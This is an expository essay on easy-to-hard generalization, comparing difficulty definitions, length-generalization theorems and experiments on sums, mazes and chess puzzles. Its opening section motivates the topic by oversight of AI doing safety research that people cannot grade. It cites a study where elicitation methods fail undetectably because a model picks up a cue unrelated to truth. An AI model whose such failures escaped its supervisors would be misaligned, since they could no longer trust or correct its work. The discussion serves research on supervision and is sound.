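# Do different definitions of difficulty explain why toy-task theory and language-model studies disagree about easy-to-hard generalization?

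## Two meanings of "hard" and the results that seem to conflict

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a machine-learning model performs on hard problems after training only on easy ones. One researcher might fine-tune a language model (train it further on a small set of examples) using high-school science questions, then test it on college questions. Another might train a small neural network to add five-digit numbers, then test it on fifty-digit numbers. Both experiments test easy-to-hard generalization, but "hard" means something different in each.

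Interest in easy-to-hard generalization comes largely from people who must supervise AI systems on work they cannot check. Labels for hard problems are expensive and unreliable. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, note that even people who have a doctorate or are studying for one can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics questions wrong. If training on easy, well-labelled problems also improves performance on hard ones, a supervisor can do without the hard labels. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, discuss the high-stakes case of using AI agents to do safety research that people judge badly. One option they consider is to train an agent on a related task that people can score, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and to rely on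 the skill transferring to the task that matters, such as designing a new experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. If nobody can grade the second task, nobody can measure the transfer directly, so supervisors have to predict it, which requires knowing when easy-to-hard generalization works.

A wrong prediction could also go unnoticed. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with challenging features they expect in real use, such as a cue unrelated to truth that a model picks up more readily than truth itself. No technique they tried, including easy-to-hard training, performed reliably well. They could detect these failures because they had held back the correct answers for testing, which a supervisor working beyond human ability could not do.

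Published studies disagree about when training on easy problems transfers to hard ones. Models trained from scratch on short or shallow problems often become much less accurate on longer or deeper ones. But large pretrained models fine-tuned on questions from lower school grades often do almost as well on college questions as models trained on college questions.

### Three kinds of difficulty

Structural difficulty is measured from the problem itself, by how long the input is, how many operations the solution takes, or how deeply those operations depend on one another. Anyone can compute it before a person or model attempts the problem. Most theory and toy experiments use it because a generator can produce, for example, addition problems of any chosen length.

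Human-rated difficulty may be the school grade at which a question appears, an expert's rating, or a record of how well human contestants did. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) describes Easy2Hard-Bench, a collection of benchmarks that bases its difficulty labels for competition mathematics, programming contests and chess puzzles on human performance. The collection's labels for grade-school mathematics and science questions come from language models' results, so a single benchmark can mix two kinds of difficulty.

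Model-derived difficulty comes from how often, or how confidently, models answer correctly. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, compute it with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. Their test-takers are several thousand language models. In the version they use, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

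P = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ)),

which is one half when ability equals difficulty and rises towards one as ability pulls ahead. The resulting order belongs to a population of models. A different population could rank the same questions differently.

Studies don't always separate structural difficulty from human-rated difficulty. Hase and colleagues list question length and the number of reasoning steps among their "human" measures, next to grade level and expert rating, and Kordi and colleagues follow them. They have a reason to, since people wrote the worked solutions in which the steps are counted. But a step count describes the solution and stays the same whether or not people find the problem easy. It therefore counts as structural difficulty here, which changes how some of the best-known results should be classified.

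### Length, step count and depth

Structural difficulty has three components that often rise together and need not.

Length is the size of the input, and a longer input doesn't always take more work. Checking whether the first letter of a string is a vowel takes the same work whether the string has five letters or 500.

Step count is the number of operations a solution needs, whether or not they depend on one another. A worksheet with the sums 2 + 3, 4 + 1, 6 + 2 and 5 + 4 has a step count of four, even though four people could each do one sum at the same time.

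Depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the result of the one before. "Start with 3, double it, subtract 1, double it, subtract 1" also has a step count of four, and its depth is four because each step after the first uses the previous result. The worksheet has a depth of one because none of its steps depends on another.

Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, make the distinction exact by representing a calculation as a graph, with a node for each input or operation and an arrow wherever one result feeds another. The graph's size is its number of nodes, and its depth is the longest path from an input to an output. They prove that a transformer (the network design behind most current language models) that writes out its working can evaluate the graph in a number of written steps proportional to its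 size. A large enough transformer that instead passes its internal state repeatedly through the same layers needs only a number of passes proportional to the depth. Two problems with the same number of steps can therefore make different demands on a model, depending on how it computes.

Depth also depends on the method. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven additions, each of which depends on the one before, so the chain is seven steps long. Adding them in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs until one remains, still takes seven additions, but the longest chain is three. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines reasoning depth for a particular algorithm applied to a particular input. For some problems, there is no known way to shorten the chain like this. The standard example in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) is computing the final output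 of a network of logic gates, where each gate depends on the outputs of earlier gates and skipping ahead is difficult.

### Two problems that swap places

Adding two 40-digit numbers is hard by any structural measure, compared with the sums that most toy experiments train on. The input has 80 digits, the column method takes about 40 steps, and because a carry can pass from each column to the next, the chain of dependent steps can be about as long. Yet the problem needs only more patience than a shorter sum, not new rules, and the *National curriculum in England mathematics programmes of study* places column addition of whole numbers with more than four digits in Year 5, when pupils are nine or ten.

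*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) reproduces a question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models that spans 57 subjects. The question asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, and the answer is "appeal to ignorance". This is taught in introductory university logic courses, but answering takes only one act of recall, and a reader who has never met the term can hardly derive it. Such questions are common in MMLU. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) concludes from the answers of 1,000 models that the overall score mainly reflects the retrieval of facts, and it names College Biology as a science subject that needs substantial recall.

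The sum is much harder than the fallacy question by structural difficulty, but much easier by school level. Training a model on recall questions like the fallacy question and testing it on long addition would therefore be an easy-to-hard experiment by the first definition and a hard-to-easy experiment by the second.

### What compounding does to long problems

Long problems have a further property that complicates any comparison. Suppose a model performs each step of a calculation correctly with probability p, and the answer is right only if every step is right. If errors at different steps are independent, the probability of a right answer after n steps is

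p × p × … × p = p^n.

With p = 0.98, this gives a success rate of about 82% at 10 steps and 36% at 50, even though the model is exactly as skilled at the fiftieth step as at the first. On the 40-digit sum, it would succeed about 45% of the time, or about 96% with p = 0.999. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the formula with its two conditions, that errors are independent and that the answer needs every step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that the model never corrects its own mistakes. It also solves the formula for the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). Success falls to one half at about 34 steps with p = 0.98, about 69 with p = 0.99 and nearly 700 with p = 0.999.

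A fall in accuracy with length therefore does not by itself show that a model failed to learn the rule. It is more informative to estimate per-step accuracy by taking the nth root of the accuracy on n-step problems. A model that scores 82% at 10 steps and 36% at 50 has an implied per-step accuracy of 0.98 at both lengths, so compounding accounts for the whole decline. If it scored 5% at 50 steps, the implied figure would drop to about 0.94, and compounding alone could not explain the decline.

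Real models do not follow the formula closely. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports on ten language models working as agents on tasks of increasing length. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where the formula gives 33.0%. This gap fits the idea that an agent tends to persist in an error once it has made one. But the average across all ten models was 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, well above the roughly 34% that the formula gives when applied to the average. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems about right.

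A fall in accuracy steeper than p^n also doesn't prove that the rule is missing. Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the facts for a simple running sum, and nearly all of the models they compared got the first step right almost every time. Per-step accuracy still fell as the task went on, partly because the models made more errors when their earlier errors were in their context. The models could do the step, but not reliably over many repetitions.

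Compounding affects the two literatures differently. A test built on length raises n by design, but one built on school grade may leave n at one, as with the fallacy question, in which case the formula predicts no loss from compounding.

### Four candidate explanations

There are at least four ways to account for the conflicting results, and more than one may be true.

- The definitions order problems differently. A model can fail on inputs that are long and succeed on questions that people find advanced, with no contradiction between the two. Kordi and colleagues suspect that reliance on human judgments of difficulty is one source of the mixed findings, although they have in mind disagreements among language-model studies.
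- Pretrained models already have the skill. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge from pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of text), which a network trained from scratch on one toy task never had.
- The yardsticks differ. Toy studies usually report absolute accuracy on hard problems, while Hase and colleagues report how much of the benefit of hard training data easy data also gives. If a model scores 30% with no training, 38% after easy training and 40% after hard training, easy data has delivered four fifths of the benefit and the model still gets most hard problems wrong.
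- The easy and hard sets lie closer together in one literature. High school and college may be a short distance for a language model, and five digits and fifty a long one. Both Hase and colleagues and Kordi and colleagues find that transfer can weaken as the gap widens.

The effects of pretraining and of the definition of difficulty are hard to separate because the two usually change together. Toy studies tend to combine training from scratch with structural difficulty, and the best-known language-model studies combine pretraining with human ratings. These are two of the four possible combinations. For example, in the toy study *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) ask on which tasks transformers trained from scratch on short inputs will achieve length generalization, meaning success on inputs longer than any seen in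 training.

| | Structural difficulty | Human-rated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | Short strings in training, longer strings in the test, as in the work of Huang and colleagues | Chess puzzles that players find easy in training, puzzles that players find hard in the test |
| Pretrained | GPT-3 fine-tuned on small multiplication problems and tested on larger ones, as in the work of Dziri and colleagues | Questions from lower school grades in training, college questions in the test, as in the work of Hase and colleagues |

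The apparent conflict is between the top-left and bottom-right cells, which differ in both the definition of difficulty and pretraining. Studies in the other two cells change only one of these factors, so their results can be used to tell the explanations apart. If the definition of difficulty is what matters, pretrained models should do poorly on longer and deeper problems, much as small networks do, and networks trained from scratch should do well on problems that people merely rate as harder. If pretraining is what matters, both predictions reverse.

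Some papers that people usually cite for the bottom-right cell also contain evidence for the bottom-left one. For example, Hase and colleagues sort grade-school word problems by the number of steps in the solution, so those experiments test a pretrained model on structural difficulty.

Studies in the same cell can still differ in yardstick or distance, so filling the cells does not rule out either explanation. To rule out the yardstick, a study has to report accuracy on the hard problems alongside the scores of the untrained model and of the same model trained on correctly labelled hard problems. Distance is harder to rule out because the gap from five digits to fifty and the gap from third grade to college have no common unit. The most a study can do is widen the gap in stages and record where transfer begins to fail.

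## What the proofs about length guarantee

Theorists of easy-to-hard generalization have mostly studied length, the kind of structural difficulty that is easiest to put into a proof. Their theorems give conditions under which correct behaviour on short strings determines behaviour on strings of every length. Whether such a guarantee still holds when people sort problems in some other way, such as by school grade, is partly a mathematical question, which has now been answered.

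### A class of rules and every short string

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) gives a simple version of the set-up. It starts with a class of possible rules, each of which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits, whatever its length. An adversary picks one as the true rule. The learner receives every string of length N or less, correctly labeled, and has to name a rule. It succeeds only if that rule matches the true one on all strings, including the infinitely many longer than N.

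A learner may fail because more than one rule fits its training data. If two rules in the class give identical labels to every string up to length N, the learner receives the same data whichever is true, so its answer is wrong in at least one of the two cases, regardless of its algorithm or computing power. Once N is large enough that every pair of rules disagrees on some string in the training data, only the true rule fits, and a learner that checks candidates one by one will find it. Chen and colleagues call the smallest such N the length complexity of the class.

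Parity is an example of this. Let f be the rule that returns 1 when a string contains an odd number of 1s, and let f_K be the same rule applied only to the first K bits. The two rules give the same label to every string of K bits or fewer. With K = 5, a learner that has seen all 62 strings of one to five bits therefore has no evidence favoring either rule. The six-bit string 000001 distinguishes them, because f gives 1 and f_5 gives 0. For any K, the string with a single 1 at position K + 1 distinguishes f from f_K.

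Since K can be any number, no single training length separates f from every f_K. Chen and colleagues get a weaker guarantee by adapting a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold, which covers any class of rules that a program can list. The learner picks the first rule on the list that fits the data. Every wrong rule listed before the true one eventually fails to fit some string, so the learner settles on the true rule at some finite length. But nobody can say in advance what that length is, and it could be far longer than anything a laboratory would train on.

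Chen and colleagues therefore look for a training length that one could compute in advance from a limit on the rule's complexity. For finite automata, machines that read a string symbol by symbol and have a fixed number of internal states, strings up to length 2c − 2 are enough if the true rule needs at most c states. Full parity needs two states. The rule f_5 needs 11, because the machine must also keep track of its position, so strings of up to 20 bits suffice to learn it. Their learner prefers the simplest rule that fits, so if it saw only strings of up to five bits, it would choose full parity even if the true rule were f_5.

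Context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as balanced brackets, have no computable bound. If they did, a program could decide whether any two grammars generate the same strings by comparing their strings up to that length, but no program can decide this for every pair of grammars.

These theorems make heavily idealised assumptions: the learner sees every short string, the labels contain no errors, and the true rule belongs to the class of rules the learner searches. The learner must also find the simplest rule in that class that fits the data, which is intractable for many classes. The theorems don't model gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used to train neural networks.

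### Which rules transformers can extend

Huang and colleagues replace automata with transformers, which brings the argument closer to language models. Their learner selects a transformer that matches the true rule on all inputs up to length n/2 and nearly minimises a penalty on the number of layers, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the attention between distant positions. They prove that, for a certain class of rules, this transformer is also correct on inputs up to length n once n is large enough. In that class, position may matter only through a repeating pattern or within a fixed distance.

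The class includes deciding whether a string contains more 1s than 0s, but not copying arbitrary strings or adding n-digit numbers. To show that the last two are excluded, Huang and colleagues imagine cutting the input in half and giving each half to a different person. For any rule in the class, the person with the first half can send a message whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and the other person can then finish the transformer's computation, whereas copying requires sending far more information.

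Parity is also outside the class, although it is one of the simplest rules for a learner that searches automata. Which rules are easy to extend therefore depends on the learner as well as the problems. The main theorem guarantees success for the rules it covers but leaves open what happens to many others, so being outside the class doesn't prove that a transformer will fail. Still, the small transformers that Huang and colleagues trained from scratch succeeded and failed largely where the theory predicted. The theory gives no figure for how large n must be. It also assumes a perfect fit and covers only transformers that encode each position separately or have no position encoding.

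*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gives bounds on training length for models with one or two layers. The paper shows how to construct, for any long input, a shorter one on which the trained model and the true rule each give nearly the same output as on the original. For example, if a rule's output depends only on the ratio of 0s to 1s, a string with 600 0s and 200 1s gets the same output as one with three 0s and one 1. If the trained model also depends only on that ratio, and it matches the rule on the four-symbol string, it must match on the 800-symbol string too. For one-layer models, the training length in the bound grows with the size of the weights, the number of distinct tokens (the units of text a model reads), the period of any repeating position pattern and the accuracy required.

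The proofs assume near-agreement on all short inputs, and the two-layer proof also assumes infinitely precise arithmetic. Another version covers average error, but it requires short and long inputs to resemble each other. A counterexample shows why this is needed. If short strings use one set of tokens and long strings use another, no training length is enough to guarantee generalization, because the switch can come at any length. Questions sorted by school grade may have this feature. A college biology question can depend on terms that no primary-school question contains, and a theorem about length doesn't cover that change in vocabulary.

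For deeper models the results are mostly negative. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no computable bound exists for two-layer programs in general in C-RASP, a small programming language built around counting. C-RASP programs express exactly the same rules as transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention, the step in which the model weighs earlier tokens. Chen and colleagues had earlier found computable bounds for one-layer programs and for a restricted kind of two-layer program.

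Their proof converts any set of polynomial equations in whole numbers into a program that accepts at least one string exactly when the equations have a solution. A computable training length would let someone check every string up to that length and so decide whether any given set of equations has a solution, which no algorithm can do. This argument does not apply to the restricted programs of Chen and colleagues because they lack constant terms, as in "at most four more opening brackets than closing ones", and so cannot recognise brackets nested to a limited depth.

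If the transformer also rounds inside attention, a computable bound does exist, but it is exponential in the size of the model. This can't be improved in the worst case, because a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can express the rule "the string contains at least 2^p copies of the letter a", which no string shorter than 2^p letters satisfies. With p = 20, the learner would have to see a string of more than a million letters to get its first positive example.

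Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues assume that the learner sees every string up to the length limit and optimises perfectly, and they argue that the task should be even harder with ordinary training on limited data. Their argument is reasonable for the worst rules in the class, but a particular rule may need strings much shorter than the bound, especially if training happens to favour it over competing rules.

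### A few long strings against many short ones

A learner can't realistically see every short string, because there are more than two quadrillion strings of up to 50 bits. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) instead assumes that the learner trains on a random sample, so its bound depends on both the number of strings and their length.

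They study transformers that round at every step and describe the disagreement between the trained model and the true rule as an automaton. This automaton never returns to a state it has left, so it can change state at most C times. Any disagreement must therefore appear on some string of length C or less. But a random string of length C will rarely reveal it, because every symbol might have to change the automaton's state. A longer random string is more likely to reveal it, because some of its symbols can leave the state unchanged.

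With an alphabet of s symbols, each new symbol moves the automaton forward with probability at least 1/s until it reaches a final state. Let a(K) be the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with success probability 1/s. If the learner trains on m random strings of length up to K, then with high probability its error rate on inputs of any greater maximum length is at most

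(s / (s − 1)) × B / (m × a(K)),

where B depends on the sizes of the models and the confidence required. Below K = C the probability a(K) is zero and there is no guarantee, however large m is.

Suppose the alphabet has two symbols and C = 10. Then a(K) is 1/1,024 at K = 10 and about 0.59 at K = 20. Doubling the string length therefore cuts the number of strings needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 600, and the total text by a factor of about 300. Longer strings bring little further gain, since a(K) is a probability and cannot exceed one.

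One of Henry and colleagues' test tasks shows why. The model must detect whether every letter of a 15-letter alphabet has appeared. No string shorter than 15 letters can be a positive example, and only about three in a million random strings of exactly 15 letters are. At 60 letters, about 78% are. They trained transformers in the ordinary way on this and two other families of tasks, then tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. Longer training strings again reduced the number of examples needed.

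The bound holds for idealised learners, one of which tries random weights until they fit the data. None of the theorems covers position encodings, and the main one assumes strings in which every symbol is equally likely. Henry and colleagues extend the result to some other distributions of strings, and to models in which part of the attention reaches only nearby symbols, a simplified stand-in for information about position. The constants in the bound are too large to give a realistic figure for a real model. Even so, the result is a reason to check whether an easy training set contains any long problems, since a handful of them may matter more than thousands of short ones.

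### When the ordering is not length

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows problems to be ordered in any way, not only by length. It starts with an infinite collection of problems, each with two possible answers, and a class of rules for answering them. A difficulty ordering, which the paper calls a hierarchy, is a sequence of finite sets X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. Each set contains the one before it and at least one new problem, and every problem eventually appears. At level n, the learner sees all the problems in Xₙ with their correct answers and must recover the rule for the entire collection.

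If Xₙ is the set of strings of length at most n, the set-up is the same as that of Chen and colleagues. The sets could also be ordered by school grade, provided each grade has finitely many questions. They could even be based on different populations of people, because the definition does not require later problems to be harder in any sense.

The domain complexity of a rule is the first level at which the learner outputs that rule and continues to output it at every later level. When levels are ordered by length, this is the training length that suffices. Yang, Li and colleagues determine exactly when a finite level exists, which depends on what the level is allowed to vary with.

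| The required level may depend on | Condition for a guarantee |
|---|---|
| The true rule and the ordering | The class of rules is countable |
| The ordering, but not the true rule | The class of rules is finite |
| The true rule, but not the ordering | The collection of problems is finite (if the class has at least three rules) |
| Neither | The same |

A class is countable if its members can be written in a single list, even an endless one. Gold's learner works for these classes too, because whatever order the problems come in, some problem eventually contradicts each wrong rule listed before the true one. If one level has to suffice for every rule in the class, the problems at that level must give each rule a different pattern of answers. A set of m problems with two possible answers each allows at most 2^m patterns, so the class has to be finite.

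With as few as three rules, there may be no level that works under every ordering. Each problem has only two possible answers, so at least two of the three rules must agree on it. There are infinitely many problems but only three pairs of rules, so some pair must agree on infinitely many problems. An ordering can place any number of those problems before the first one that tells the two rules apart.

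For parity, the rules f and f_5 agree on every string that has only 0s after the fifth bit. An ordering could begin with a million such strings, each longer than the last. The learner would then see strings of a million bits or more and still be unable to tell f from f_5, although the six-bit string 000001 would distinguish them.

In a finite class of rules, every ordering of the strings eventually works, and the choice of ordering affects only the level the training strings must reach. Practical families of models contain infinitely many rules, so *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* sorts the rules by complexity, as the length theorems do, and considers how the required level grows as more complex rules are included. For any rate of growth, some ordering of the strings makes the required level grow faster, even with the same rules and the same measure of complexity. The paper concludes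 that a length-generalization result is only "a bound for the length hierarchy". The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to the same transformers when the strings are sorted by recursion depth, length of reasoning or theorem difficulty.

Changing the ordering can also help. For any countable class of rules, the paper constructs an ordering whose mth level separates the first m rules on the list. Another ordering may therefore be much better or much worse than length, and the theorem does not establish which.

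Exact recovery is a stricter standard than any benchmark score, but Yang, Li and colleagues show that the result also holds under a weaker one. Even if learners may make a few errors under a fixed test distribution, no number of levels guarantees low error under every ordering. A learner can, however, score well without having found the rule. Suppose exactly one problem in an endless list has the answer 1. A learner that answers 0 until it reaches that problem makes at most one mistake, yet no fixed amount of training is sure to reveal which problem is the exception. Language-model studies measure accuracy, so a high score on hard questions does not by itself mean that the easy ones were enough to identify a rule.

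### Long items in a set that people call easy

A teacher might sort bit strings by how hard pupils find it to say whether the number of 1s is odd. The string 000001 would probably go into the easy pile, since it has only one 1, while 10111 is shorter but needs more care. If a model were trained on the easy pile, its training data would include a string that separates f from f_5, and its hard test might consist of shorter strings. This experiment goes from easy to hard by the teacher's ratings but from long to short by length, so success in it would not conflict with any theorem about short training strings.

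The same can happen when people sort arithmetic by school grade, since long column additions would count as easy items.

Long items in an easy set do not ensure success, however. They must be items on which the competing rules disagree, and a million strings ending in 0s do not qualify. Whether a grade-sorted set includes such problems depends on the actual questions and the rules the model might learn from them, and neither can be inferred from the label "grade 3".

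### Pretraining text as part of what the learner has seen

The same definitions cover pretraining without any change. The observed region is everything the learner has seen with its answers, and *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* gives the web as an example of a training domain. The observed region is the easy set for a network trained from scratch, and the pretraining text plus the easy set for a pretrained language model.

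Hard test problems may therefore already lie inside the region, perhaps in slightly different words, and the test would then involve little or no extrapolation. Pretraining can also affect the result without including the test problems. Suppose the pretraining text included 000001 with its correct parity. That example would have ruled out f_5 before the experiment began. Fine-tuning on strings of up to five bits would then seem to teach the model a rule that holds at every length, while the same strings would still leave two candidates for a network trained from scratch. The outcomes would differ even though both experiments use the same definition of difficulty and the same easy set.

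A larger body of text makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In a variant of their set-up, Yang, Li and colleagues let the learner draw random examples from a training distribution. If that distribution can produce every problem and the class of rules is finite, a single sample size is enough, with high probability, to learn any rule in the class. If some problems can never appear, the learner may fail even when the distribution can produce infinitely many others, because two rules may agree on every problem it can produce. The learner needs text that includes problems on which the competing rules give different answers.

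The theorems apply only loosely to language models. They assume that every observed problem comes with the right answer and that the learner makes full use of it. But web pages contain mistakes and unanswered questions, and a language model doesn't retain everything in its training text. Treating the pretraining text as an observed region shows one way pretraining could produce success on hard problems, but doesn't measure how often it does.

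### Difficulty as the model's own success rate

Some recent theory defines difficulty without using the form of a problem or human opinion. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that train on their own correct answers. In each round, the model answers a batch of questions, a checker keeps the correct answers, and the model trains on those. The easy-to-hard schedule uses the easiest level in the first round and the hardest in the last, while the comparison schedule uses an even mixture of all levels in every round.

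The difficulty of a level is the model's expected reward on it, so this is model-derived difficulty. When answers are either right or wrong, the expected reward is the share of questions the model gets right in one attempt. Liu and colleagues assume that the levels keep the same order of difficulty for every model close to the pretrained one, and that the ratio between success rates on neighbouring levels stays within fixed limits.

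That ratio provides a common unit for the distance between easy and hard, which digit counts and school grades do not. Liu and colleagues tested it by having a small Llama model find the shortest path between two points in a graph. The advantage of the easy-to-hard schedule tended to be largest when the success rate on the first level was at least 1.15 to 1.41 times the rate on the second. A model that solved 60% of the first level would then solve at most about 52% of the second at a ratio of 1.15, and about 42% at 1.41. The advantage tended to shrink when the gap was smaller or larger than this.

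They also used a mathematics dataset already divided into easy, medium and hard sections. On sums with several additions and subtractions, the model Qwen3-8B scored 10.6 percentage points higher after training on the sections in order than after training on the mixed schedule. On finding the nearest whole-number root, it scored 6.6 points lower.

None of this is easy-to-hard generalization in the strict sense, because the later rounds train on hard questions. The proof compares the minimum performance each schedule guarantees, which may differ from its actual performance. The theory also requires a model that already gets some hard questions right. If a network scores zero on fifty-digit sums, the ratio of its easy to hard success rates is infinite and the theory does not apply. The theory therefore suits pretrained models that are partly competent from the start, but it does not cover the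 typical failure in toy experiments.

### Possible cause and actual cause

In principle, the definition of difficulty alone can decide the outcome, since the same learner with the same class of rules can succeed under one ordering of the problems and fail under another. But in the proofs, an adversary who knows which problems are informative creates the unfavourable orderings by putting those problems last. Nobody has shown that sorting science questions by grade puts the informative ones early, or that sorting by length puts them especially late in the tasks used in toy studies. Showing either would require knowing which rules a given model is likely to learn and which problems distinguish those rules.

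The proofs are even less useful for deciding whether the definition of difficulty or pretraining explains the published disagreement, since both can work in the same way. Sorting problems by grade may put informative long problems in the easy set, and pretraining may expose the model to such problems beforehand. Either would turn failure into success, with results that look the same.

The theorems establish when only one rule fits the data, but gradient descent may fail to find that rule even then. It may also find the right rule much earlier, while many wrong ones still fit, if the network is biased towards it.

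## Experiments on models trained from scratch

Only experiments can show whether gradient descent finds the right rule. Networks trained from random weights on a single task are useful for this because prior knowledge can't explain their success. Most such experiments use structural difficulty. Chess experiments are an exception, since people have rated the difficulty of millions of positions.

### Running sums, mazes and chess puzzles

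*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) trained small networks on three tasks and tested each network on harder problems of the same kind.

- In prefix sums, the network reads a string of bits and outputs, at each position, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The input 1011 should give 1101. Training strings had 32 bits and the main test strings 40 or 44.
- In mazes, the network sees a picture of a maze and marks the shortest path from start to finish. Training mazes were 9×9 and test mazes 13×13.
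- In chess, the network sees a position from the middle of a game and marks the square the best move starts from and the square it ends on. It trained on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385, and the test used 100,000 rated above that.

An answer counted as correct only if all of it was right.

The chess ratings do come from people. The puzzles are from Lichess, a free chess website that uses a chess engine to find suitable positions in its users' games. Players with known ratings then attempt each puzzle, as Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) describe in *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples*. The site updates both ratings as if the player and the puzzle had played a game, and the puzzle's rating settles after hundreds or thousands of attempts. The chess task is therefore a rare test of human-rated difficulty without pretraining. It is imperfect because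 a puzzle's rating covers a sequence of moves, but the network has to find only the first. Schwarzschild and colleagues also warn that the ratings may be a weak guide to how much computation a puzzle needs.

The experiments compared two kinds of network. A feed-forward network passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers. A recurrent network passes its input repeatedly through the same small block of layers, so it can make more passes during testing than in training.

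Recurrent networks solved 25% to 35% of the 40-bit sums when they made no more passes than in training, little better than feed-forward networks of the same depth. With more passes they solved over 90%, while feed-forward networks with up to 528 layers never exceeded 53%. A network trained with 20 passes solved about half of the larger mazes with 20 passes and over 70% with 25. Extra passes improved results on chess only modestly.

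Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained both kinds of network directly on the longer strings and larger mazes. Both kinds then solved nearly all of these harder problems, so the feed-forward networks could solve them but did not learn how from the easy ones.

### The same three tasks with a better network

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, made two changes to the recurrent network. They gave it the original problem again at every pass, and they trained it partly from half-finished solutions so that it could not rely on a count of its passes. They then tested it on much larger problems.

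| Training problems | Test problems | Improved recurrent network | Feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit sums | New 32-bit sums | 100% | 99.8% |
| 32-bit sums | 48-bit sums | 100% | 27% |
| 32-bit sums | 512-bit sums | 97% | 0% |
| 9×9 mazes | New 9×9 mazes | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 9×9 mazes | 13×13 mazes | 99.9% | 38% |
| 9×9 mazes | 59×59 mazes | 97% | 0% |
| Easiest 600,000 chess puzzles | New puzzles from the same range | 94% | 83% |
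| Easiest 600,000 chess puzzles | The next 100,000 by rating | 83% | 61% |

These averages leave out training runs that did not reach 99% accuracy on their training data, including about half of the chess runs.

The feed-forward results roughly fit the idea that the definition of difficulty determines the outcome. Accuracy fell to zero on the largest sums and mazes but only from 83% to 61% on chess. The recurrent networks showed the opposite pattern, losing about three points on sums 16 times as long as those in training and eleven on chess puzzles just beyond the training range.

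The feed-forward networks failed partly because each layer passes information only one position along. The last bit of a 512-bit sum depends on the first bit of the input, but the feed-forward network for sums had only about 124 layers, so information from the first bit could not reach the last. Chess puzzles that people rate as harder still use a 64-square board, so information doesn't have to travel further.

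The network solved 27% of the 48-bit sums. Limited reach does not explain the failures, because the network had more than enough layers. Compounding errors do not explain them either, because at the per-bit accuracy it had on 32-bit strings, the network would have solved about 99.6%. It had learned something that worked at 32 bits but failed on most 48-bit sums.

The chess result is harder to interpret. The test puzzles start at the difficulty where the training puzzles stop, so the increase in difficulty may be small, and Bansal and colleagues found an apparent ceiling on much harder puzzles. It is also unclear how much of the eleven-point loss is a failure of transfer, because some puzzles may be difficult to learn from any training set and there is no network trained on the hard puzzles for comparison.

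More recent work suggests that better training alone will not close the gap. In *DART*, Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) used the same maze and chess data to test a new training method, in which a second network judges whether the answers look like correct ones. Under standard training on 9×9 mazes, two runs differed only in their random seed, yet one solved nearly all 31×31 mazes and the other only about 48%. The new method raised the average to 99.9%. On chess, every variant they tried, old or new, peaked between 79% and 85%. Tran and colleagues suggest that mazes get harder mainly by getting larger, whereas a chess puzzle requires choosing among many plausible moves, and their networks have no explicit way to explore a line of play and back out of it.

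### Size, starting point and loops

A maze can become harder without becoming larger. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested the best maze network of Bansal and colleagues by changing one feature of the test mazes at a time. With 3,000 passes, the network solved every test maze up to 99×99, more than a hundred times the area of the training mazes.

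The training mazes also always started at a dead end and had no loops, so exactly one route led to the finish. When Knutson and colleagues let the start square have more than one open neighbour, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Accuracy also fell rapidly when they added loops. More passes did not help in either case.

The network probably fails on mazes with loops because it learned to block off dead ends until only the route remains. In a maze without loops, this method always gives the shortest path, but in a maze with loops, it leaves the loops in the answer. Over 143,000 test mazes, the network's output matched this method 98.8% of the time. The training mazes had no loops, so none of them could distinguish filling dead ends from finding the shortest path. Parity and its truncated version present the same problem, except that here no number of loop-free training mazes would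 have exposed the difference.

Dead-end filling can't fully explain the results, since it would also work from a start with several neighbours. Retraining on a set with even a small fraction of looped mazes greatly improved accuracy on mazes with loops but did not improve extrapolation.

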